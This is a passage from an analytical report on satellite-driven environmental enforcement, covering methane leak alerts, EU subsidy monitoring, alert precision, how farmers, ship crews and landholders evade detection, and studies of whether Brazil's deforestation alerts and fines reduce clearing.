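But many releases have ended by the time anyone looks. Even if everyone meets the deadlines for an urgent case, up to 14 days can pass between the image and the operator's search for the source:

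7 days (UNEP's notice) + 1 (opening a file) + 1 (contacting the operator) + 5 (finding the source) = 14 days

For the least urgent cases the total is 28 days. A release during maintenance may last only a few hours, so a site visit would find nothing and the company's logs would be the only evidence left. The IEA therefore tells officials that failing to find a source doesn't mean there was no emission. It also says that MARS detections are very rarely wrong, but it gives no error rate, and UNEP, which runs the system, helped with the guidance. Still, the review by two specialists and the absence of false positives in the 2024 blind test make the claim more plausible.

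Most notices get no answer. The response rate rose from 1% to 12% in a year, according to Bloomberg's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025). The IEA reports that governments with an official contact respond to notices about nearly a third of the sources, compared with 2% in the 14 notified countries without one. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen answer almost every notice. The IEA credits the official contacts for the difference, but governments that appoint one were probably already more willing to answer. UNEP and the charity Bloomberg Philanthropies now aim to raise countries' response rates to 80% by 2030, a level that only ten countries have reached.

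The answers themselves are revealing. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026), in *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System*, report on behalf of the team that runs MARS:

| Stage | Number | Share of notified sources |
|---|---|---|
| Sources notified | more than 1,500 | |
| Sources with an explanation from the operator or government | more than 170 | about 11% |
| Sources fixed | nearly 25 | under 2% |

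According to the replies, most of the plumes came from short events that the operator was permitted to carry out, such as planned maintenance or an emergency release. In those cases the satellite had detected a real plume, but there was probably no violation. If a program had fined the operator of every site with a confirmed plume, most of the fines in this group might have been wrong for that reason alone.

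That conclusion depends on the companies' honesty and on who chose to reply. An operator with a neglected valve may be less willing to reply than one with a permit, so the 89% of sources without an explanation could include a larger share of avoidable leaks than the explained ones. The number of repairs also understates how many leaks were avoidable, because Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues don't count a source as fixed if the repair is temporary or will take months or years.

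Sometimes the notice goes to the wrong company. The IEA advises officials to check that UNEP has suggested the right operator and, if the company says the site isn't its own, to contact other operators nearby. In a recent American case, UCLA's STOP Methane Project changed the companies it held potentially responsible for two of the ten sites on its list of large, frequent emitters (*New Details Revealed*, October 2026). It made the changes after a tip, work by an advocacy group and the discovery of new documents, none of which a satellite could have detected.

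### The American programme that made operators answer

The United States tried to make a reply compulsory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies outside groups to look for releases of at least 100 kilograms of methane per hour, under rules described in its *Methane Super Emitter Program*. The groups can use satellites, aircraft or ground vehicles. Aircraft matter because the smallest release that any satellite team detected in the 2023 blind test was 200 kilograms per hour, twice the EPA's threshold.

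A group has 15 days from the detection to submit its evidence. The EPA passes the evidence on to the operator unless the submission is incomplete or the agency is reasonably certain that some of the information is wrong. The operator must start investigating within five days of the notice and report the findings within 15 days. If the leak breaks certain EPA standards, the operator has to repair it. The agency publishes the notice without a company's name and adds the name when the operator reports. If no report arrives on time, the agency names the operator it reasonably believes to be responsible.

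This is a low standard for sending a notice, but a notice only starts an investigation. A false positive takes up some of the company's staff time. A company that receives a notice for somebody else's site can say so before the EPA publishes its name, but it loses that protection if it ignores the notice.

The programme isn't operating. In July 2025 the EPA delayed its implementation until 22 January 2027, and EPA (2025), a final rule from that December, upheld the delay. Reuters' *US will rescind policy targeting oil and gas industry methane leaks* (2026) reported on 7 October that the agency would soon propose scrapping the programme, and it formally did so on 27 October. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the EPA cites legal concerns, questions whether the programme is necessary and argues that operators already get timely information about large leaks from other sources. The proposal isn't final,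 since the agency must still take public comments for at least 48 days after officially publishing it.

California's own satellite programme has helped stop 50 large leaks, 30 at landfills and 20 at oil and gas sites, according to figures from the governor's office reported in Newsroom America's *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite* (2026). The figures show that operators do find and fix real leaks after satellite notices, but without the total number of notices, we can't calculate what share of them identified real leaks.

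### Farmers who can answer with a photograph

The European Union handles farm subsidies differently, often letting farmers under suspicion settle the matter with a phone. Farmers claim payments for particular parcels of land and declare what they grow or do there. Since 2023 each member state has had to run an Area Monitoring System, which compares those declarations with satellite images taken throughout the year.

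Some farmers receive payments for mowing a meadow during a required period. Grass reflects less near-infrared light after mowing and more as it regrows, so software checks satellite images from that period for a drop and a recovery. Paying agencies commonly label the result green if the images fit the farmer's claim, red if they contradict it, and yellow if the images are inconclusive, perhaps because cloud covered the meadow in the important weeks.

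Small and narrow parcels often cause errors. With 10-metre pixels, a strip of land 15 metres wide contains at most one full pixel across its width, and depending on how the grid lines up, it may contain none. In that case every pixel covering the strip includes part of a neighbouring field, so the software may attribute the neighbour's crop to the farmer's parcel.

If the images don't settle the question, the agency can ask the farmer for a geotagged photograph, taken with an app that records the place, direction and time. The farmer can usually also correct or withdraw the claim before a deadline without a penalty, so an honest mistake corrected in time costs only the payment for that parcel. The agency can check some cases in the field, but it doesn't have to send an inspector to every yellow parcel.

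This works well because the farmer has both the evidence and a reason to provide it. A photograph of a mown meadow is more informative than an empty patch of sea because it can show that the software was wrong. But if the agency asks in October about mowing in June, the grass may have grown back before the farmer can photograph it. Farmers who are old, ill or without a good phone may also miss the request, and the agency could take their silence as an admission.

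Member states have to test the quality of their monitoring system every year. Farmers' own corrections would be a poor substitute for this test, because a farmer might withdraw a valid claim on a tiny parcel if the payment is too small to justify disputing the alert. Suppose the software flags 1,000 parcels and farmers withdraw their claims on 400 of them. If 100 of those claims were valid, the software would have been right about only 300 of those 400 parcels.

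### An unconfirmed alert may still be correct

An alert is false if the event it flagged didn't happen. It is unconfirmed if nobody has established that the event happened, whether because no one checked, the check came too late or the inspector couldn't decide. Critics and defenders of satellite enforcement can make a system look very bad or almost perfect by choosing whether to count unconfirmed alerts as false.

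| Programme | Alerts | Checked or answered | Confirmed | Penalised or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, 2023–25 | 2,741 | 89% | At least the 42% that led to a penalty | 42% penalised |
| CleanSeaNet, 2022–23 | 7,731 | 44% | 7% | First penalty reports due in 2028 |
| MARS, since its launch | More than 1,500 sources | About 11% | Two specialists confirm each plume before the notice | Under 2% fixed |

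The percentages in this table are shares of all alerts or notified sources. The last column is the worst guide to precision. It would put MARS's precision below 2%, although MARS is probably the most accurate of the three at determining whether an event occurred.

For CleanSeaNet it is possible to do better than choosing between the extremes. Let *r* be the share of checks that confirm pollution and *s* the chance that a check confirms a slick that was real. If inspectors never confirm a slick that wasn't there, then

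precision = r / s

About 16% of checks confirmed pollution, so the answer depends on *s*, which nobody has measured across Europe. The next table also shows how many of the 7,731 alerts would have been false in each case, assuming the unchecked alerts were as accurate as the checked ones.

| Chance that a check confirms a real slick | Precision of the alerts | False alerts among 7,731 |
|---|---|---|
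| 90% | 18% | about 6,400 |
| 50% | 32% | about 5,300 |
| 20% | 80% | about 1,600 |

If EMSA's alerts had triggered automatic fines, 6,400 or 1,600 of them could have been for pollution that never existed, and the same inspection results would fit both numbers. The 20% in the last row isn't an absurd assumption for a country with few aircraft, because inspectors in the invented example about delay would reach it after about 13 hours.

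The assumption about unchecked alerts could also be wrong. Authorities may prefer to check large slicks close to a ship, which are more likely to be real, and ignore faint ones far from shore. The precision across all alerts would then be lower than these estimates. A fair test would choose alerts at random and send an aircraft to each within about an hour.

Agencies could remove much of the uncertainty by recording in more detail what inspectors found at each check. "Not confirmed" could mean that the crew saw algae where the satellite had shown a slick, which is good evidence of a false positive, or that it saw clean water ten hours later, which is hardly evidence at all. São Paulo's officers could record whether they found standing forest, a permit or a clearing without a known culprit. The state would then know whether it needed better images, better permit records or more investigators.

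## How do people avoid being detected?

Some cases are missed by chance, such as a small fire that burns out between two satellite passes. Others are missed because people know how the monitoring works. Satellite pass times are public, INPE publishes the minimum size of clearing that its maps include, and a ship's crew controls the signal that identifies the ship. Showing that offenders deliberately used a blind spot is much harder than showing that they benefited from it, which is usually easy.

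### Crop fires after the satellite has passed

Farmers in the north-west Indian states of Punjab and Haryana harvest rice in October and November, then have little time to clear the straw before they sow wheat. Many burn it illegally, and the smoke drifts towards Delhi. The Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM), the federal body responsible for the air around Delhi, counts the fires with polar-orbiting satellites, which pass over a field only once or twice a day. The Wire's *Govt data on farm fires does not paint entire picture* describes a three-hour monitoring window that ends at 1:30 pm.

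Geostationary satellites stay above the same part of the Earth and produce an image every 10 or 15 minutes. Their pixels are several kilometres wide, so the images show when large fires burn but not which farmer lit them. Scientists at the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) used this kind of data to track the daily peak in fires, according to The Tribune's *Farmers shift stubble burning time to dodge satellite tracking*. The Indian research group iFOREST did a similar analysis and mapped burnt fields in sharper images, according to The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025). The official counts in the table come from Bajwa's *Punjab logs highest number of stubble burning cases* (2026).

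| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Official fire count, Punjab, Haryana and the Delhi area | 78,549 in 2021 | 6,082 in 2025 |
| Time of peak burning, Punjab and Haryana | 1:30 pm in 2020 | 5 pm in 2024 |
| Share of large Punjab fires after 3 pm | 3% in 2021 | More than 90% in 2024 and 2025 |
| Burnt cropland, Punjab and Haryana | 2022 level | 25–37% lower in 2025 |

The official count fell by 92%, while the burnt area fell by about a third. A change in timing could explain most of the difference, because the count depends on both the number of fires and the share that burn while a satellite is overhead. Suppose that burning in Punjab fell by 30% and the share of fires before 3 pm fell from 97% to 10%. The count would then be

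0.70 × 0.10 / 0.97 ≈ 0.07

of its old level, a drop of 93%. Punjab's official count did fall by about 93% between 2021 and 2025. The match is partly luck, since the 3 pm figures cover only large fires and the burnt-area comparison starts in 2022. But the arithmetic shows how a modest reduction can look like a near disappearance.

The official count fell in 2025, as it had every year since 2021, but the actual number of fires may have risen that year. Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, counted fires with a South Korean geostationary satellite and found more in 2025 than in 2024, though fewer than in 2021, 2022 or 2023, according to NASA's *New timing for stubble burning in India*. The polar-orbiting satellites had detected record low numbers of fires in 2024, but Jethva saw no matching fall in smoke, NASA reported.

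Burnt area is a better guide to the total because a field stays black after the fire goes out. But the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), a research institute in Delhi, found that maps from the European Sentinel-2 satellites identified only 59% of burnt fields, according to Business Standard's *77% of Haryana farmers admit evening stubble burning to evade satellites* (2026). Those satellites usually return every five days, and a farmer can plough the field before the next pass. If farmers have learned to plough sooner, the burnt area will also have fallen by less than the maps suggest.

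### Did the farmers mean to evade the satellites?

The ISRO scientists wrote that the peak in burning moved "to avoid detection by polar-orbiting satellites", but satellite images can't show a motive. Farmers may prefer the late afternoon because the straw is drier or they have finished the day's harvesting, but those reasons already existed in 2020, when the peak was at 1:30 pm, so they don't easily explain a shift of three and a half hours in four years.

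CEEW's survey of about 1,500 Haryana farmers, carried out between January and March 2026, provides more direct evidence. Around 77% agreed that burning between 4 pm and 8 pm to avoid satellites was prevalent. They were describing what happens around them, though Business Standard's headline reported that 77% admitted it. Only about 6% said they had burned any of their own straw, which CEEW considers an underestimate because farmers fear penalties and stigma. A farmer can also copy a neighbour's timing without thinking about satellites.

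Together, the survey and the change in timing are good evidence that many farmers burn late on purpose. They don't show how many, and the survey covers only Haryana, where most large fires had already occurred after 3 pm since 2019. Punjab's later shift is larger and better documented, but the evidence about motive there is less direct.

Punjab has also made real progress. It now has about 160,000 machines for dealing with straw, according to Business Standard's *Farm fires fall on paper, but are satellites missing evening-hour burning?* (2026), and these could explain much of the fall in burnt area.

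Evasion may also make the remaining fires more harmful. In some models, smoke from evening fires builds up more than smoke from early-afternoon fires, because the layer of air near the ground is shallower at night and its winds are weaker.

### A higher count in 2026

Punjab's official fire count rose by 41% in 2026, from 5,114 to 7,206, while Haryana's fell by 45%, from 662 to 362. Punjab's worst day was 8 November, during Diwali, when satellites detected 1,152 fires. Punjab's farmers may have burned more, or more of them may have burned while a satellite was overhead. Comparing the count with the geostationary record for the whole season would help to distinguish between these explanations.

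That record does show a surge in evening fires in the last four days of October, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi's smog came from farm fires lit after NASA's satellite passed* (2026). The newspaper compared Delhi's smog at the end of that period with two cleaner October nights that had the same weather. Two nights are a small sample, but the matching weather makes it less likely that weather caused the smog.

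Smoke in Delhi is a poor check on a single day's satellite fire count, because smoke takes time to reach the city and depends on the wind. On 14 November, crop fires contributed about 13% of the fine particles in the city's air, although satellites had detected only 80 fires in three states that day. On Diwali, with more than 1,000 fires in Punjab, the share was 5%. This difference doesn't establish that hundreds of fires went undetected on the 14th.

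Comparing the number of detected fires with the amount of straw burned is more informative. Hindustan Times' *Correct count of farm fires needed* (2026) cites official estimates that farmers burn roughly a third of Punjab's straw. Punjab had about 3.29 million hectares of rice in 2026, so a third would be about 1.1 million hectares. A pixel of the sharper polar-orbiting sensor covers 14 hectares. Even if each of the 7,206 detected fires had filled one of these pixels, they would account for about 101,000 hectares, less than a tenth of the estimated total.

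Many of the missing fires are probably too small or too brief for the usual satellite sensors to detect. *Why satellites may be undercounting Punjab's farm fires* (Rafiuddin, Ignatious and Rishikesh P, 2025) reports that these sensors had detected 7 of the 169 fires, or 4%, that CEEW researchers found in high-resolution images. Evasion makes the undercount worse, but the count would be low even without it.

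### Punjab's ground checks

Farmers in Punjab face several penalties. By 19 November 2026 the authorities had imposed fines in 2,372 cases, opened 2,066 police cases and put a "red entry" in the land records of 2,200 farmers, according to IANS's *Punjab records 6,874 stubble-burning cases; Rs 11.94 crore environmental compensation imposed* (2026). A red entry can make it hard to sell or mortgage the land. The fines average about 5,000 rupees, or less than $60. (The total in the IANS headline implies ten times as much, but it conflicts with the figure from the day before and looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

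Officials normally visit the site before penalising anyone. They had visited 6,425 of the 6,874 places where satellites had detected fires, and confirmed burning at 2,704, or 42% of those visited. IANS does not explain why they did not confirm burning at the other 3,721.

When an official reports no fire where a satellite detected one, the detection may be a false positive, but thermal sensors don't often detect a fire where nothing is hot. The official could also have gone to the wrong field, since one pixel can cover several farms, or arrived after the farmer had ploughed in the ash. Or the official may have found a burnt field and reported that there was no fire.

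Officials have reasons to leave fires unconfirmed. The authorities had sent 1,958 warnings and show-cause notices, which demand an explanation, to the officers responsible for preventing fires and had begun prosecuting 41 officials, according to IANS's *Punjab records more stubble-burning cases than entire 2025 season* (2026). CAQM had also told the civil and police chiefs of six districts to explain why it shouldn't act against them. An unconfirmed fire stays in the satellite count, but the officer can cite the lack of confirmation in reply to such a notice and avoids opening a police case against someone in the same village. Officers have less reason to confirm fires, though one accused of doing nothing might want some confirmed cases to show.

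The totals don't show how often this happens. If 90% of the detections at inspected sites were real fires, officials failed to confirm about 3,080 of them, whether through delay, mistakes or dishonesty. If only 42% were real, they missed none. Officials in Patiala confirmed 62% of the detections they checked, and those in the rest of Punjab confirmed 41%, but Patiala's officials may simply have arrived sooner.

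Ground checks don't make up for the fires that satellites miss in the late afternoon either, because officials mostly go where satellites have detected something. A farmer who burns at 5 pm probably won't get a visit, even though burning the same amount at 1 pm would risk a fine and a police case.

### Oil at night and smog on unmonitored days

Ben Vollaard's *Temporal displacement of environmental crime* (2017) has some of the strongest evidence that offenders respond to a gap in monitoring. Vollaard studied oil discharges that Dutch coast guard aircraft found in the North Sea between 1992 and 2011. The aircraft's radar could detect a slick in the dark, but the crew could not confirm by eye that it was oil. This made a conviction less likely at night, because the ship's owner could contest the evidence in court.

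Vollaard used the seasons to test whether ships discharge more oil at night to avoid prosecution or for innocent reasons, such as crews cleaning tanks at the end of a shift. At 6 pm the North Sea is dark in December and light in June. A crew following a routine would discharge at the same hour all year, but a crew avoiding prosecution would wait for sunset. Vollaard found that the timing of discharges shifted with sunset. A similar test for India would be harder because satellites pass at the same hours throughout the burning season.

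Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to expose evasion of air-quality monitors on the ground. Many American monitors took a reading only once every six days, on a schedule that the EPA published in advance. Satellites also measured particles in the air on the days in between, and Zou found about 1.6% more pollution on those days.

Weekends can't explain the gap between monitored and unmonitored days, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn. The gap was largest in areas at risk of breaching the federal limit. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some of them helped to reduce pollution on those days. The evidence that people responded to the schedule is strong, but Zou's data don't identify which factories or officials did so. Asking residents to drive less on a monitored day is legal, but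 it makes that day's reading a poor guide to the other five.

### Small clearings, cloud and slow damage

Brazilian landholders could exploit the minimum clearing size that the main Amazon map records. Someone who clears ten separate 6-hectare patches destroys 60 hectares of forest, but none of the patches appears on the map unless they merge.

Richards and colleagues (2017), in *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?*, compared PRODES, the official deforestation map, with a global map of lost tree cover and with satellite records of fires. The three followed similar trends until about 2008, when the government began to rely more heavily on PRODES for enforcement. After that, PRODES showed a much steeper decline than the other two. They estimated that PRODES missed about 9,000 square kilometres of forest loss between 2008 and 2012, and argued that landholders had switched to types of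 clearing, and to clearing types of vegetation, that PRODES did not cover.

The timing fits their explanation, but the maps also measure different things. PRODES leaves out regrown forest and tree plantations, which the global map can include. The severe drought of 2010 also led to fires that killed trees without anyone clearing the land. Constant differences would matter less, but a drought in the middle of the period could have widened the gap.

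*Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (Kalamandeen et al., 2018) later confirmed the move towards smaller clearings. It found 46% fewer new clearings above 50 hectares in 2008–2014 than in 2001–2007, but 34% more below 1 hectare. Evasion could explain this, but so could enforcement that stopped large ranchers while poor families continued to clear small plots for crops. The study also covered the whole Amazon, including countries where PRODES has no legal role, and a landholder hiding from PRODES would not need to stay below 1 hectare.

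A more convincing test would look for an unusual number of clearings just below the 6.25-hectare limit. If landholders were deliberately staying under it, there should be many more clearings of 5.5 to 6.25 hectares than of 6.25 to 7, and the difference should be larger on big ranches, whose owners could easily clear more. INPE's separate map of small clearings makes this test possible. Without such a test, the evidence of intent is much weaker than for crop fires or oil.

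Cloud usually delays detection rather than preventing it. A landholder who fells trees in the rainy season may escape an optical DETER alert for weeks, long enough to finish the job before inspectors arrive, but PRODES will usually map the clearing in the next dry season. Rain also makes it harder to move machinery and burn the felled trees. Radar could show whether landholders choose cloudy months to evade DETER, which optical records can't do because cloud hides the clearings.

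*Gradual damage* is harder to deal with. A rancher can remove the valuable trees, burn the undergrowth and sow grass beneath the trees that remain. The canopy may look enough like forest to keep the land off the PRODES map for several years. Matricardi and colleagues (2020) found that between 1992 and 2014, people, fire and fragmentation degraded more of the Brazilian Amazon than people cleared. Most of this degradation probably was not meant to evade satellites, since loggers take only the trees they can sell and fires escape from nearby pasture. INPE includes degradation in DETER, so inspectors can still find it, but a bank that relies on PRODES would not.

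### Ships that go silent

A fishing crew can hide its identity by switching off the vessel's transponder. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch and colleagues (2022) looked for gaps of at least 12 hours in the signals of vessels that were far from shore and in areas where satellite reception was good enough to pick up a working transponder. They found more than 55,000 gaps between 2017 and 2019 that appeared deliberate, and estimated that these hid up to 6% of the activity of tracked fishing vessels.

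Many of the gaps were next to the national waters of Argentina and West African countries, where a foreign vessel that plans to cross the boundary has an obvious reason to hide. That makes illegal fishing more plausible, but good fishing grounds also lie along these boundaries, and crews hide their positions from competitors too. A captain may also switch off the signal in an area with pirates, and equipment can fail. Welch and colleagues therefore have fairly good evidence that crews hid on purpose, but weaker evidence that they meant to break the law.

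A vessel that has never carried a transponder has no gap in its tracking data for investigators to notice. Paolo and colleagues found in a study of radar images that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Not all of these vessels were trying to avoid detection, because many countries do not require their vessels to broadcast publicly, and some use private tracking systems instead.

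Crews can also broadcast a false position or another ship's identity. Software can find the clumsier attempts, such as a ship that appears to cross dry land or one identity that appears in two oceans at once. Radar can help expose the others, for example when a ship broadcasts a position in port but radar shows no vessel of its size there. This mismatch is much better evidence of deception than a missing signal, because an honest crew might leave a transponder off by mistake but would rarely broadcast a convincing false route by accident.

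In *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, Park and colleagues (2020) used transponder signals, radar, high-resolution images and the bright lamps of squid boats to identify more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin in North Korean waters in 2017. United Nations sanctions prohibited that fishing. Most of the boats broadcast no public signal, but a crew fishing for squid at night can't easily switch off the lamps.

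### Farms with new boundaries

Brazilian landholders can change the map that links them to a clearing. Because they draw their own boundaries in the CAR, a rancher can redraw the property to leave out an embargoed area or register part of it under a relative's name. The farm-credit rule makes splitting especially attractive. Consider an Amazon ranch of 16 fiscal modules with 12 hectares of recent clearing:

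| | One property | Four properties of 4 modules, with the clearing divided between two |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing per property | 12 hectares | 6 hectares on two of them, none on the others |
| Above the 6.25-hectare limit? | Yes | No |
| Credit check begins | January 2027 | January 2028 |

Brazilian rules require an owner to register adjoining land as one property. To register it as several, the owner would have to put some of it in other people's names, as the rancher in the Pará embargo case allegedly did.

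An auditor can compare old and new versions of the registry and look for boundaries that moved soon after an alert or embargo. The auditor can also check whether neighbouring properties share an owner, address or loan guarantor, or sell cattle through the same account. The public version of the registry does not name the owners, so only the authorities can do much of this.

Landholders also change their boundaries for honest reasons, such as correcting a bad map, selling land or dividing it among heirs. A change that removes exactly the cleared area a week after an embargo is strong evidence of intent to evade enforcement, but splitting a farm after a parent's death is not. It is unclear how common manipulation is, because the evidence comes mainly from individual cases and the government has validated too few registry entries.

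### Why accuracy falls once penalties begin

All these forms of evasion limit how far an agency can trust an accuracy test. Before a penalty exists, offenders have little reason to hide, so researchers test the system on people who aren't trying to beat it. Once detection can lead to a penalty, some people change their behaviour. A measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to influence it, which economists call Goodhart's law.

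Suppose 1,000 people burn their fields each year, and a satellite system detects 90% of fires in its usual hours and produces 100 false positives. After the government introduces fines, everyone keeps burning, but the half who know when the satellite passes start burning in the evening, when the system detects only 10% of fires.

| | Before fines | After fines |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 1,000 | 1,000 |
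| Correct detections | 900 | 500 |
| False positives | 100 | 100 |
| Share of fires detected | 90% | 50% |
| Precision | 90% | 83% |
| Poorly informed farmers among those correctly detected | 50% | 90% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Detections fall by 40%, which a minister could present as a success even though there is no less burning. The share of penalties that are mistakes rises from one in ten to one in six, because guilty farmers can avoid the satellite and innocent ones have no reason to try.

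Evasion also changes who gets caught. Nine out of ten detected burners are now people who didn't know the satellite's timetable, perhaps because they don't follow the news or belong to a farmers' organisation. They are no guiltier than the farmers who waited until evening. If the agency uses its cases to predict who will offend, it will conclude that poorly informed farmers do most of the burning.

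Retesting the system after fines begin would help only if the test could detect evasion. If researchers compare the detections with other images taken at 1:30 pm, they will find the same high accuracy as before. PRODES has a milder version of this problem because validators such as the Goiás staff used the same type of satellite image as the mappers.

### What makes evasion harder

In October 2026 the Indian government told states to monitor crop fires after 3 pm, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre issues instructions for states to monitor stubble burning after 3pm* (2026). Punjab also used drones for the first time that season and put low-cost sensors in the worst districts. Longer monitoring hours should help, but if the hours are fixed again, farmers could burn even later.

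**Combining sensors** works best when they have different blind spots. A geostationary satellite can reveal an evening fire within minutes, a drone or a sharper satellite image can then identify the field, and a burnt-area map can show fires that both missed. Adding a sensor with the same weakness helps much less. If polar-orbiting satellites detect 4% of fires and burnt-area maps detect 59%, using both would detect only about 61%, assuming their misses are independent.

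The agency also has to decide what to do when sensors disagree. If it acts when any one of them detects a fire, evasion is difficult but there are more false positives. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false positives, but an offender then has to avoid only one sensor. A sensible compromise would be to send an inspector after a single detection but require independent evidence for a penalty.

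Better coverage can create new errors. CEEW's burnt-area maps are about 75% accurate overall. If half the test fields had burned, the maps would have wrongly flagged about 9% of the unburnt ones, which is far too many for automatic fines. Reducing the smallest area a forest map records also leads to more false detections.

**Unpredictable timing** removes the advantage of knowing the timetable. Suppose a drone team can watch an area for 2 of the 10 hours between noon and 10 pm. If it always flies from 1 pm to 3 pm, it sees only the fires lit then. If it chooses its hours at random, it sees about 20% of all fires, whenever farmers light them. Random flights find more fires if fewer than 20% occur between 1 pm and 3 pm. They would work better in Punjab now, where fewer than 10% of large fires occur before 3 pm, but would have worked worse before burning shifted to later in the day.

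Agencies can do little to hide when a satellite in a fixed orbit will pass over, but they can keep drone flights, patrols and requests for commercial images secret until afterwards. Zou's results support keeping air monitors' schedules secret too, though running the monitors every day would be better. This secrecy doesn't prevent a fair hearing, because the agency can tell a farmer who contests a fine how and when it collected the evidence without revealing future flights.

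**Random ground checks** are the best way to measure how much evasion has weakened detection, but they have to include places where the satellites detected nothing. If inspectors visited 1,000 randomly chosen rice fields soon after harvest and found 300 burnt, they could check how many of those 300 had appeared in the official count. The 300 would include fields burnt in the evening, in small fires or under cloud. The agency could repeat the checks each year to see whether detection was getting worse. A farmer could still plough a burnt field before the visit, so the agency would need to choose fields at short notice and visit them quickly.

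Rechecks would also test the inspectors. Punjab could send officials from another district to a random 200 of the 3,721 sites without a confirmed fire, and give them sharp satellite images from the day after the detection. If they found that 60 of the fields had burned, the original officials probably missed or concealed about 1,100 fires across all the sites. To make honest reporting easier, CAQM would have to stop counting every fire in a district against the officer who reports it.

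## Does satellite-driven enforcement reduce the damage?

An official count of fires or clearings can fall because enforcement deters people from doing damage, but also because they hide it better, beef prices drop, or voters elect a new government. To measure what enforcement achieves, researchers have to estimate how much damage people would have done without it. Much of this research concerns Brazil's DETER alerts.

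### Using clouds to measure the effect of inspectors

Comparing places with many fines to places with few is misleading because IBAMA sends inspectors where people are clearing forest. Places with more fines therefore tend to have more clearing, even if the fines reduce it. When Assunção, Gandour and Rocha made this comparison across 521 municipalities in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2023), fines appeared to have no effect.

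They needed something that changes how many inspectors go to a place without changing how much people want to clear there. They chose clouds. From 2006 to 2016, the period they studied, DETER used optical images and couldn't issue alerts for land under cloud. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure how much of each municipality cloud hid from DETER each year.
2. Check whether IBAMA issued fewer deforestation fines in a municipality's cloudier years.
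3. Check whether people there cleared more forest the following year, once they had seen fewer inspectors.

Assunção and colleagues knew of no record of where inspectors had gone, so they counted fines instead, because inspectors who find illegal clearing nearly always issue a fine, whatever else they do. They compared each municipality with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected the whole region in a given year.

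The published results make it possible to follow the calculation. An extra 10 percentage points of cloud went with 0.97 fewer fines in a municipality and about 4.9% more clearing the next year. If the missing fines explain the extra clearing, each fine prevents about

4.9% / 0.97 ≈ 5%

of the municipality's clearing in the following year. The average municipality had about 10.5 fines a year. Raising enforcement by half would add 5.25 fines and reduce clearing by roughly a quarter, which is the paper's main result.

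The study shows more clearly that enforcement reduces clearing than by how much, because the margin of error is wide. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of one fine runs from about 0.4% to 9.6%, so raising enforcement by half could reduce clearing by anything from 2% to 50%.

### What must hold for the cloud method to work

The paper's method requires clouds to clearly affect the number of fines. The standard test of this gave a score of 10.1, just above the conventional minimum of 10, and the score fell slightly below 10 in some further checks.

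For the estimate to hold, clouds must also affect the next year's clearing only through enforcement. That might not be true if, for example, rain made felled trees harder to burn, so Assunção and colleagues adjusted for rainfall and temperature, as well as farm prices.

PRODES, which they used to measure clearing, can't see through cloud either. They adjusted for areas hidden from PRODES in the year they were measuring. But if cloud hid a clearing the year before, analysts might record it as new a year late. Cloudy years would then seem to lead to more clearing even if inspectors made no difference.

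Assunção and colleagues found that clouds in a future year did not predict clearing in the current one, as expected if the link is causal. They also used NASA cloud data to examine the years before DETER. From 2006 onwards, more cloud was followed by more clearing the next year. From 2002 to 2004 it generally was not, and the one clear result in those years linked more cloud to less clearing. Clearings that PRODES found late should have produced the same pattern in both periods, so they probably don't explain the result, although three years is a short period for comparison.

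### Did the clearing move elsewhere?

If a raid only pushed ranchers into the next municipality, it would save no forest. An earlier version of *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019) tested whether fines in one municipality led to more clearing in neighbouring ones. It used three definitions of a neighbour: municipalities that shared a border, the three nearest, and those within 100 kilometres.

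With all three, more fines in one municipality led to less clearing in its neighbours. This is plausible because ranchers hear about nearby raids, and DETER covers the whole region, so moving next door doesn't make detection less likely. But the result no longer appears in the abstract of the 2023 version.

Neither version tests whether people moved much further, such as from the Amazon to the Cerrado savanna. The yearly totals in INPE's *Deter 2025/2026* allow a rough check. Between 2022 and 2023, clearing fell by 4,668 square kilometres in the Amazon and rose by 323 in the Cerrado. Even if displacement caused the whole increase, it would have offset only 7% of the Amazon's reduction. The share could be higher if clearing in the Cerrado would otherwise have fallen.

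### Three conditions for an alert to save forest

The cloud method measures the effect of enforcement as a whole. It doesn't show how much the alerts contribute, since IBAMA also finds offenders through tip-offs and patrols. Alerts can reduce clearing only if they are informative, inspectors use them, and farmers respond by clearing less. "Satellites and Fines", a chapter in Ferreira da Silva Filho's *Essays in Public Economics* (2022), tests each condition with data from 2011 to 2020 on about 20,000 squares, each 15 kilometres wide, that cover the Brazilian Amazon.

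DETER's alerts covered about 10% of the area that PRODES mapped as cleared in 2011, and more than 40% by 2020. The share of alerts that PRODES confirmed as clearing also rose, reaching 70% in 2019. Most of the false positives were in degraded forest, where the satellite had detected a real change but some trees were still standing.

In the month of a deforestation alert, the chance that IBAMA issued a fine in that square rose by one percentage point. It was two points higher in each of the next two months, and the effect disappeared after nine months. Alerts for mining or selective logging had no such effect on deforestation fines, which suggests that inspectors were responding to the content of the alerts.

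| Squares with new clearing | With an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squares | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of at least one fine that year | 22% | 6% |
| Part of that chance caused by alerts | 7 points | None |

Overall, squares with clearing had a 13% chance of a fine. Alerts raised that chance by 7 percentage points in 40% of the squares, or by about 3 points on average across all of them. IBAMA would therefore have issued most of the fines without DETER.

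Alerts also made inspections cheaper and somewhat more effective. An additional inspection cost about 7,000 reais when it followed an alert and 16,000 when it did not. Inspectors seized equipment in about 8% of cases, and this share was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher when they issued the fine in the same month as an alert.

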